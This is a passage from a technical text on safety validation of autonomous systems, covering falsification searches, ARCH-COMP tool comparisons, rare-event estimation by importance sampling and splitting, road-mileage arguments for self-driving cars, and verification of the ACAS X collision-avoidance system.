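Suppose the braking car has 3 m to spare on a dry road, where it brakes at 6 m/s². With probability 0.1% the road is wet and the car brakes at 5 m/s², which is too weak to stop in time. The camera takes ten images per second and misses the obstacle in 1% of them, independently. Each miss at the start delays the reaction by 0.1 s and uses up 2 m. With λ = 100, the totals are:

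| Run | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road, obstacle seen at once | crash | −6.9 |
| Dry road, first two images missed | crash | −9.2 |
| Dry road, first ten images missed | crash | −46 |
| Dry road, obstacle seen at once | stops | −100 |

The crash on the wet road scores best. The penalty λ has to be large, because with λ = 5 the safe run would score better than every crash. Even with a large enough λ, the method returns only the most likely failure it found, because a learned policy may never try the sequence that scores best.

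Researchers have used adaptive stress testing on an aircraft collision-avoidance system without access to the simulator's state. According to the Stanford AI Lab, they could influence a run only through the seed of the random-number generator. They used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which restarts every run from the beginning and spends more simulations on opening steps that have earned high rewards. Because a given seed always produces the same disturbance, the search can replay promising opening steps and then try new seeds.

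### Why searches stall

Robustness sometimes cannot guide the search. One test problem for falsification tools is a car with an automatic transmission, which must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. A gear is either engaged or not, so there is no margin to measure. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) mention in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* that some tools score this condition as plus or minus 1 and others as plus or minus infinity. Every acceptable run then gets the same score, so an optimiser can do no better than random search.

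The score can also have flat stretches when the quantities are continuous. The robustness of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment of a run, so a change that affects only other moments does not affect the score. One remedy is to use a smooth approximation of robustness that also depends on other moments. CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool, instead computes a reward at each step based on how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation.

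Mixed units can also mislead a search, because the larger quantity dominates the score, as in the rule for two aircraft. Another rule for the car with the automatic transmission says that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 50 for the first eight. A run breaks the rule if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm but the car still reaches 50 in those eight seconds. The robustness is the larger of two numbers: the engine's peak rpm minus 3,000, and 50 minus the car's top speed in the first eight seconds. A run that peaks at 3,400 rpm therefore scores 400 whether the car reaches 30 or 45. The optimiser then tries only to lower the engine speed, which tends to slow the car too.

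Engineers can rescale the quantities if they know their ranges. ForeSee, another tool, avoids comparing them. It picks one part of the formula at a time, minimises that part's robustness, and uses a tree search to decide which part to work on next. The results in Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, suggest the problem is real. On the engine rule, random sampling found a failure in all ten runs, using 472 simulations on average. ForeSee also found a failure in every run, using an average of 252. ARIsTEO, which uses ordinary robustness, succeeded in only four runs, though its use of an approximate model may partly explain this.

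### Finding more than one kind of failure

A search that finds failures can keep returning the same one. In the camera example, adaptive stress testing finds the wet-road failure every time the engineer restarts it, so the engineer never learns about the missed images. Adding a term that rewards unexplored disturbances helps, but someone has to decide how different two failures must be to count as separate.

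A more ambitious aim is to sample from the distribution of failures,

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P_fail for failing runs, and 0 for all others.

In the example, about ten wet-road crashes would appear for every crash caused by missed images, so a few dozen samples would probably show both. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) approximates this distribution with a sampler that chooses each disturbance according to the current state. In scenes with several road users, the number of states grows too fast to treat the scene as a single problem, so the thesis solves smaller problems separately and combines the results. It also uses genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection, to produce readable descriptions of the disturbances that cause failures. A description such as "The first two images miss the obstacle" is more useful to an engineer than a list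 of pixel errors.

The diffusion model for intersection crashes, mentioned at the start, has the same aim. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data, so it can represent several different kinds of failure without a separate search for each. But if the training data contain no crash caused by missed images, the model is unlikely to generate one, so variety among the generated failures is weak evidence that no kind of failure is missing.

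### What the tools found in 2026

Eight tools took part in the 2026 competition. The problems include the automatic transmission, a line of cars following one another, a pacemaker and a steam condenser. Each tool made ten runs per requirement, of at most 1,500 simulations each. The table shows how many runs found a failure and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs. A dash means the tool has no result.

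| Requirement | Random sampling | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Slow engine implies slow car | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| Last two cars keep returning to a safe gap | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | – |
| Complicated rule about two gaps | 10 (37) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |
| Pacemaker's beat count stays in range | 6 (576) | – | 0 | 10 (4.8) |
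| Steam pressure stays in range | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Many of the problems are easy. With a fixed input format and five synthetic models excluded, random sampling broke 15 of the 24 requirements in every run. Success on those 15 is weak evidence that a search method is effective. Random sampling never broke five of the others.

CRLFal did better than the warning about reinforcement learning would suggest. It searched for violations of 16 requirements on the transmission and the line of cars, with a limit of 100 simulations per run. It succeeded in all ten runs for 15 requirements and in eight of ten for the other, and the average number of simulations never exceeded 53.

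GLLMPro uses GPT-5, a large language model, to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, a description of the inputs and the robustness of earlier attempts. GPT-5's first attempt broke the speed limit in every run, probably because the input names "throttle" and "brake" make it obvious how to go fast. On the complicated gap rule, where the names help much less, it did worse than random sampling. These problems have also been public for years, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training. Repeating the experiment with renamed signals would be a good test.

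The simulation counts make some tools look more efficient than they are. FlexiFal's developers chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error, and the reported counts don't seem to include those trials. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a hint for each requirement by hand. Khandait and colleagues name no winner, which seems right given how much the preparation differed.

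### Re-running the counterexamples

A claimed counterexample is easy to check because anyone with the simulator can rerun the same disturbances, but the competition only began doing this in 2021. Ernst and colleagues ran the failing inputs reported by the tools through reference models, and a surprising number of the claims failed the check.

The worst case was FalCAuN, which reported failures of the engine rule in 49 of 50 runs, and the check confirmed none of them. FalCAuN searches a simplified model with a few discrete signal values, and the failures it reported came close to violating the rule on the real model but did not. Another tool, Breach, had an invalid result because somebody had copied a requirement incorrectly. In one case the checker, which was part of the competing tool FalStar, rejected correct results from other tools because it used FalStar's incorrect settings for a requirement.

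Some disagreements came from arithmetic. Moving between MATLAB releases appeared to change results by 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰, which matters only if a run lies almost exactly on the limit. The discrepancies were much larger for the fuel-control model, whose equations are hard to solve accurately, and Ernst and colleagues could not explain them in time.

The 2021 check accepted near misses to allow for numerical errors. If the tool had reported a failure, a run that reached a speed of 119 could count as breaking the limit of 120. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but a developer who wants to show that a system can fail should look for a violation larger than the numerical error.

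By 2026, rounding had caused the opposite mistake, in which the checker rejected valid inputs. The rules for the fuel-control model require throttle angles below 61.2 degrees, but the file format rounded some angles just below this limit to exactly 61.2.

### When a search finds nothing

One counterexample that recurs on replay proves that the simulated system can fail. Track tests can show whether the real system fails in the same way. A search that finds no failure shows much less, and it doesn't give a failure probability, because the search didn't draw its samples from the environment model.

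The speed-limit problem shows how misleading the numbers can be. Random sampling found no failures in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. By the rule for clean trials, those 15,000 simulations support the claim that fewer than 0.02% of inputs break the limit, with 95% confidence. The claim is probably true, but it applies only to throttle and brake settings drawn evenly from their whole range, which is not how people drive. A driver who simply keeps accelerating may break the limit every time. A guided search can't support even this limited claim, because each sample depends on the earlier ones.

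The steam condenser shows more clearly that a controller can be unsafe even when a search finds no failures. Its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a simulation. No tool found a violation in 2026, but FReaK, which didn't enter that year, had found one in all ten of its runs in 2025. It needed an average of 45 simulations, and the checker confirmed every failure. Three tools had also found failures in 2021, one of them by trying regular pulses as input. In these successful searches, the steam flow could vary freely. When the flow had to stay constant within each of 20 equal segments, no tool found a failure in any of the three years, and it is still unknown whether one exists.

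Part-X, one method in the competition, fits a statistical model to the robustness values to estimate what fraction of the possible inputs lead to failure, even when its search finds none. For the condenser with free inputs, its 95% interval in the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues runs from 0 to 0, although the same report includes failures found by FReaK. The input formats may differ, which could explain this. It is harder to explain why Part-X gave an upper bound of 0 on a rule about the gaps between all five cars, where it found failures in nine of ten runs. Since small changes to the failing inputs should also lead to failure, the true fraction must be above zero.

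Coverage measures describe how well the tested disturbances fill the space of possible ones, without using statistics. One measure, *dispersion*, is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. Each simulation of the line of cars needs 40 values, a throttle and a brake setting for each of 20 segments. Trying every combination of only the highest and lowest settings would take about 1.1 trillion simulations, so 1,500 leave almost all of the space untested. Corso and colleagues describe a rule that stops testing once new samples no longer improve coverage. This can save time, but coverage also stops improving when a search is stuck.

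When a search finds no failures, developers can test the search itself by planting a fault. They can weaken the brakes in the simulator, or put back a bug they have already fixed, and run the same search with the same budget. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that there are none. If it finds the fault quickly, developers have some reason to think it would have found similar ones, but they still can't estimate the probability of faults that nobody thought to plant.

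## Estimating how often a system fails

A search can find a simulated run in which a car crashes, but its developers also need to know whether crashes occur once in a hundred runs or once in a hundred million. To estimate that frequency, they must either draw runs from the environment model p or draw them another way and correct for the difference.

### Counting failures in random runs

*Monte Carlo* estimation draws N disturbance sequences from p, simulates each one and divides the number of failures by N. Suppose the braking car starts 65.4 m from the obstacle, with the same worst-case reaction as before, so that it crashes if its braking rate b is below 4 m/s². Let b follow a normal distribution with mean 6 m/s² and standard deviation 0.5 m/s². A rate of 4 m/s² is four standard deviations below the mean, so the failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one run in 32,000.

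The number of failures in N runs varies by roughly the square root of its expected value, N·P_fail. The relative standard error of the estimate is therefore about

1/√(N·P_fail).

An error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which here means 3.2 million runs. At one second per run, that is more than a month of computing. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the same precision takes 100 billion runs, so plain Monte Carlo is too slow when failures are rare. The formula doesn't depend on the number of variables in the simulation, however, so the method works as well for a busy junction as for one car.

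### Drawing the rare runs on purpose

*Importance sampling* draws runs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, that produces failures more often. Let I(x) be 1 if the disturbance sequence x leads to a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

P_fail = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx.

The last expression is an average over draws from q in which each failure counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. An engineer can estimate it by simulating N runs from q, adding up the weights of the failing runs and dividing by N. The estimate is correct on average if q can produce every failure that p can.

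For the braking car, let q be a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on 4 m/s². About half the runs now crash. The weight is e^(8b − 40), so a crash at b = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure and one at b = 3.5 as only 0.000006. A standard error of 10% takes about 450 runs, 7,000 times fewer than sampling from the original distribution would need.

The saving depends on where the proposal is centred. A proposal centred on 5 m/s² needs about 5,300 runs because few of them crash. One centred on 3 m/s² needs about 3,200. Nearly all of those crash, but most involve much more severe braking failures than the few near 4 m/s², which account for most of the weight.

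The best proposal is the distribution of failures described earlier. Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly P_fail, so a single run would be enough. But writing down this proposal requires already knowing P_fail, so practical methods approximate the proposal instead.

### When the proposal misses a cause

Suppose the braking car has a second way to fail. In one run out of 10,000, the camera misses the obstacle, independently of the road, and the car never brakes. The true failure probability is then about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

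An engineer who doesn't know about the camera fault uses the same proposal as before, which changes only the braking rate. There is a 96% chance that none of the 450 runs includes a camera fault. If none does, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a measured error of 10%, although the true value is four times as high. The measured error is small because it is calculated from the spread of the weights in these runs, which include no crashes caused by the camera fault.

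This proposal can produce camera faults, so the estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but this helps little in practice. Even if one of the 450 runs has a camera fault, its braking rate will usually be close to 4 m/s², so its weight will be tiny. The average is correct only because, in very rare repetitions, a run combines a camera fault with an ordinary braking rate and gets a huge weight.

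Engineers can limit the damage by drawing half of the runs from p itself, which keeps every weight at or below 2, so the estimate no longer depends on rare, enormous weights. But this doesn't make the camera fault easier to find, because they still need about 30,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If those runs contain no crash from an unknown cause, the clean-trials bound also limits how common such crashes can be.

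### Proposals that adapt

Choosing a good proposal by hand is easy with one variable but very hard with hundreds. The *cross-entropy method* starts with p as the proposal and simulates a batch of runs. It keeps the 10% of runs that came closest to failure, fits a new proposal to them using their weights, and repeats. With large batches and a fixed standard deviation, the centre of the proposal for the braking car moves from 6 to 5.1, 4.3 and then 3.9 m/s².

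Longer runs are harder because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio per time step. If random mismatches change each ratio by about 10%, the weight after 200 steps typically varies by a factor of four in either direction, so a few runs dominate the estimate.

One remedy is to choose each disturbance according to the current state. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, prove that this can give the ideal proposal if the simulator is deterministic apart from the disturbances. Let v(s) be the probability of failure from state s, and let s′ be the state that disturbance x leads to. The ideal rule is

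π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s).

It makes a disturbance more likely in proportion to the probability of failure after it. Multiplying the ratios for a whole run cancels all the intermediate values of v, so every run has the weight v(s₀), which is P_fail. A program can compute v by working backwards from the failures, but only for small problems. In the traffic simulation, each vehicle has 900 possible states, so two vehicles have 810,000 joint states and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴.

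For larger problems, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network that takes the state and returns a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The program keeps a set of trajectories and repeatedly uses the current network to draw a candidate replacement for each. A candidate with a higher weight always replaces the old trajectory, and one with a lower weight replaces it with a probability equal to the candidate's weight divided by the old trajectory's. During training, near misses also get a small weight, because otherwise almost every candidate would have a weight of zero. After each round, the program refits the network to the trajectories in the set.

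The method was tested on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs per method. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true failure probability.

| System | Time steps | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
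| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or right, but in the experiment the cross-entropy proposal pushed it in only one direction and so missed one cause of failure. The estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only five percentage points across the ten trials, so an engineer who repeated the calculation would have got nearly the same wrong number each time. Plain Monte Carlo was also far off in most trials, but its unreliability was clear because only about one failure is expected in 50,000 runs and the estimates varied widely between trials.

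The state-dependent proposal found both directions. Its average bias was at most 6% on all four systems, which is too small to measure here because the "true" values are themselves uncertain by 4 to 7%. Each of those values came from ten million plain runs, which produced only 200 to 660 failures. The network represents each disturbance with a single normal distribution, so it could still miss a cause of failure if two very different disturbances could lead to failure from the same state. Delecki and colleagues leave more flexible proposals to future work.

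### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

*Multilevel splitting* defines a series of levels between ordinary behaviour and failure, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from one level to the next. It needs no proposal distribution. For the braking car, the levels could be braking rates below 5.36, 4.84, 4.45 and 4.14 m/s². One run in ten falls below the first level, one in ten of those falls below the second, and so on. The probability of going from the last level to failure, below 4 m/s², is about 0.32, so the probability of failure is 0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

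The program simulates ordinary runs and keeps those that fall below the first level. It copies them, makes small random changes to the copies and discards any change that takes a run back above the level. The changes must keep the runs distributed according to p among those below the level. The program then counts how many runs fall below the next level. If random disturbances arrive throughout a run, the program can instead save the state when the run reaches a level and restart several copies from there with new disturbances.

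In the best case, splitting takes about 19,000 runs to reach a 10% error, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo and 450 for a well-placed proposal. In practice it takes more because the copies resemble each other. Splitting can also miss a cause of failure. If the levels depend on the braking rate, a run with good brakes and a camera fault looks safe until the crash, and the program may discard the runs most like it at the first level.

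### Replacing the simulator with a statistical model

Splitting requires a measure of how close each run came to failure, but some systems return only a yes or no, such as a neural network that either detects a runway in a camera image or doesn't. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) handles this case with a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's results with little computation.

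Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the probability of failure at every input and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. In each round the program chooses three inputs to simulate:

- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for unknown failures
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one drawn from the predicted failures, with likely ones more common.

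All three choices depend on how likely an input is in operation, though for the first two this likelihood matters less in later rounds. After the last round, the program evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 inputs and adds up the probabilities of the predicted failures.

The runway detector belonged to an autonomous cargo aircraft project, and Moss and colleagues write that they were using the method to supplement its certification. A flight simulator produced images for different approach angles and distances from the runway. The detector failed on 571 of the 999 images simulated, and the program estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. At that rate, plain Monte Carlo would produce about six failures in 999 runs on average.

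However, plain Monte Carlo would need only about 17,000 runs to measure a probability of 0.58% with a 10% relative error. That many runs may have been feasible, and they would have provided an independent check. The detector has no other such check, so any error in the surrogate carries over into the estimate.

Such an error can be large. In a test with two separate failure regions and 90 runs, choosing points only near the predicted boundary gave an error of 94% in the estimated failure probability. The surrogate still classified 96% of the input space correctly, because failures occupied only a small part of it. Exploring uncertain inputs alone gave an error of 4.4%, and using all three rules together gave an average error of 3.6%.

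### The probabilities that go in

All these methods estimate the failure probability under p, and Moss and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the chosen model of approach angles and distances. In the braking car example, increasing the standard deviation of the braking rate from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s² raises the failure probability more than 13-fold, from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴.

Suppose the developers estimated the standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² from 50 braking tests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.62 m/s², and the corresponding failure probabilities differ by a factor of almost 800. Reducing the simulation error from 10% to 1% would waste computing time. The developers need more braking tests, and some should be on the worst roads, because 50 ordinary stops provide almost no evidence about whether the normal distribution still holds four standard deviations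 from the mean.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

The best-known use of importance sampling for self-driving cars is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which Feng, Sun and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They built a traffic simulation in which the surrounding cars mostly drive as people do in recorded data. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of these cars makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The program can compute how likely each manoeuvre is both in ordinary traffic and under the network, so it can weight every crash correctly.

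Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. A run without a crash gets a reward of zero, and a crash gets a penalty that grows with its weight. A large weight means the trained traffic produces this kind of crash too rarely compared with ordinary traffic, so the penalty pushes the network to produce it more often. Most moments in traffic involve no danger and give the network nothing to learn from, so they removed these moments from the training data and joined up the rest, which is the "dense" part of the method. In the basic highway experiment, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

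They counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. Plain Monte Carlo reaches that precision after observing about 30 crashes.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
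| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of 2,100. The weights vary from crash to crash, so the method needed about 290 crashes to reach the precision that 30 ordinary ones would give. The counts don't seem to include the simulations used for training. Developers can reuse the trained traffic for several cars, since without retraining it tested a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic did.

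Feng and colleagues checked the two-lane result against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic, and the crash rates agreed. At a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per test, those tests include only about 37 crashes. That is good evidence that the overall rate isn't wrong by a factor of two, but it is too few crashes to confirm the rate of each type very precisely.

The results from the test tracks need more caution. A real car drove on an empty track while its software received simulated traffic, and nobody can check the results by repeating 20 million such tests in ordinary traffic. The braking car, with a single random quantity and a well-placed proposal, would need about 136 runs for the same precision, so it is surprising that a whole car driving among many others should need only 117 or 156. The network may have learned an excellent proposal for these two tracks, but the measured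 error would also be small if the proposal missed an important kind of crash.

One version of Feng and colleagues' method underestimated the crash rate. Its training data came from the same traffic policy that was being trained, so crashes the policy rarely caused also rarely appeared in the data. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress. They avoided the problem by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy.

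The simulations vary the movement of other vehicles and the shape of the road. These are two of the six layers in a common description of driving scenarios; the others include weather, temporary events such as roadworks, and traffic rules. A crash that happens only in fog cannot occur in either the ordinary or the trained traffic, so agreement between their results is not evidence about how often that crash would happen.

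### How many miles would be enough

Developers can avoid the environment model altogether by driving on real roads. If human drivers cause λ deaths per mile, the rule for clean trials gives the mileage quoted earlier for 95% confidence:

n = ln 20 / λ = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering this distance without a death, so it would usually fail the test. A car ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

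Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculate the miles needed when accidents do occur. The last row of the table assumes that the car really is 20% safer than human drivers and that the developers want an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
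| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the car is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, by the same square-root rule as for simulated failures. The fleet of a hundred cars described earlier would take 400 years to record that many. If the car is only 5% safer than human drivers, showing this takes 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes, and in America it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Injuries and crashes are much more practical to measure, but a car that has fewer minor crashes doesn't necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

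Kalra and Paddock conclude that some uncertainty about safety will remain when autonomous cars go on sale. They recommend pilot studies, which would move part of the testing to vehicles already in public use.

In the early 1990s, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had already argued that testing can't establish the failure rates required of flight-critical software, around 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Running several independently written programs together doesn't solve this, because they may fail on the same inputs, and showing that they don't would take just as much testing.

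Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument in 1993 using Bayesian statistics. If assessors initially know almost nothing about the failure rate and then see t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of working for the next 1,000, and only about a 0.1% chance of working for the next million. Any stronger claim needs evidence other than the test record.

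### Updates and prior evidence

The mileage calculation works only while the car stays the same. If the hundred cars receive new software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles, less than 1% of the 275 million needed. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) still consider a constant failure rate a useful approximation in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*.

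Most updates change only part of the system, so discarding all the miles driven before an update would be wasteful. But counting them in full requires evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If assessors are 95% sure that the old version was safe enough and 90% sure that the update didn't make it worse, they can be at least 85% sure that the new version is safe enough. Each further update with the same doubt lowers that minimum by another 10 percentage points, so little assurance is left after several updates.

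Reliability growth models extrapolate the trend in failures as developers find and fix bugs. Zhao and colleagues warn that engineers can't trust these models in advance, especially for highly reliable software, which produces few failures to fit them to.

Evidence from proofs and simulations can reduce the number of test miles needed. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the part of their prior belief that they can justify, and a program finds the least favourable conclusion compatible with it. Suppose they are 90% sure that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. About 76 million miles without a death would then make them 95% sure that the car is no worse than human drivers. If they start only 50% sure, they need 300 million miles, which is no improvement on the plain calculation. The method seems sensible, but most of the difficulty is then in justifying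 the 90%.

### Random miles or chosen scenarios

Because random miles are so slow, much of the industry tests chosen scenarios instead, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Zhao and colleagues define the failure probability per scenario, θ, as the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. If the scenarios fall into n types, then

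θ = θ₁·Op₁ + … + θₙ·Opₙ

where θᵢ is the failure probability within type i and Opᵢ is the share of driving that this type makes up. A high score on a list of difficult scenarios doesn't give θ unless the testers also know these shares. Within each type, they must also correct for having picked the hardest cases.

Testing can also improve a car, because developers fix the faults it reveals. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches on this basis with a simple model adapted from software testing. The car has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q per random scenario, and developers repair it perfectly as soon as one test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

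q(1 − q)^t.

If testers instead run tᵢ tests of each scenario type i, and each of those tests reveals the fault with probability dᵢ, the expected failure probability is q times the product of (1 − dᵢ)^(tᵢ) over all types.

Suppose there are 100 scenario types and 100,000 tests. Scenario-based testing runs 1,000 tests of each type, while random testing runs each type in proportion to how often it occurs in real driving. The fault affects one type and has q = 10⁻⁵ in both rows of the table.

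| Type with the fault | Share of driving | Failures within that type | Expected θ after random tests | Expected θ after scenario-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Common | 20% | 1 in 20,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Scenario-based testing nearly always finds the fault in the rare type, because it runs 1,000 tests there and random testing only about 100. It usually misses the fault in the common type, where random testing runs about 20,000. Neither approach is always better. With equal numbers of tests per type, scenario-based testing wins if the affected type makes up less than 1/n of driving and loses if it makes up more. (The paper's last sentence on the losing case says that scenario-based testing gives the lower failure probability, but the argument before it shows the opposite.)

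The model leaves out the main attraction of scenario-based testing, that experts can run more tests where they expect problems. If they guess well, they can beat random testing in both rows. But the number of faults they find is a poor measure of success. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of those would improve safety less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

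Most chosen scenarios run in simulators, so Zhao and colleagues also propose a test of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator needs at least 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The confidence is only 83%, so the developers improve the simulator. The new version has 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

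They then run 50,000 simulations and obtain a 95% interval of 2.7 to 3.0% for the rate in the simulator. The test allowed the simulated and real rates to differ by two percentage points, so the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 5%, and more simulation won't narrow this range. The problem is worse for rare events. A sample of 500 road scenarios will normally contain no fatal crashes, so a simulator that can't produce one would still match the sample on fatal crashes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that trust in a simulator must also depend on the quality of its physical models and development.

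## One collision-avoidance system checked by several methods

Researchers have applied most of the methods described so far to ACAS X, a family of systems that warn aircraft of an imminent collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration started developing it to replace TCAS, the system that all large passenger aircraft must carry. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, instructs pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is the version for drones, and the part of it studied here gives instructions to turn. The systems are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft breach the separation rule given earlier by coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

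### From a table to 45 networks

The designers compute the advisories by optimisation, modelling an encounter as a Markov decision process that gives the probability of each next state under each advisory. A near collision carries a large penalty, and an advisory carries a small one because needless alerts disrupt pilots. Dynamic programming works backwards in time to score every advisory in every state, and the system issues the one with the best score. The resulting policy allows a little risk where avoiding it would require many more alerts.

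*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the drone version. The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right. A state consists of the distance to the intruder, its bearing and relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table covers 120 million states and takes up over 2 GB, but older certified aircraft computers need a representation smaller than about 120 MB.

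Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to imitate the table. Running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and vertical time (nine values).

These networks are a research prototype, not the deployed system. The standards committee RTCA SC-147 designed ACAS Xu around lookup tables, and the networks are an alternative design (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*). A fault in the networks is therefore not evidence of a fault in the standard system.

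### Proving which advisories are safe

The earliest of these checks was of the airliner version. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues couldn't verify its enormous table directly, so they worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory prevents a near collision.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 ft/s. An intruder at the same height approaches head-on, with a closing speed of 1,000 ft/s. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, and the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 6,050 feet away. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, and may accelerate downwards at a third of gravity in the meantime, the required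 distance rises to about 30,000 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that no near collision can happen if every advisory stays within its safe region. The proof assumes that neither aircraft turns, that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant and that the system has the exact positions of both aircraft. They then compared the regions with the advisories for all 648 billion states stored in the table, which took eight days on 480 processor cores.

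A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory would have passed. When the pilot had to follow the first advisory forever, about 15 billion of 196 billion states were counterexamples. But ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory a few seconds later. With one later correction allowed, between 32 million and 899 million of all 648 billion states were counterexamples, depending on the assumed pilot response. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no advisory passed, for example because the two aircraft were already too close to manoeuvre.

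Not all of the remaining counterexamples are dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The comparison may also have missed dangers, because ACAS X interpolates between the stored states in flight and nobody checked the interpolated values. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call this step a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

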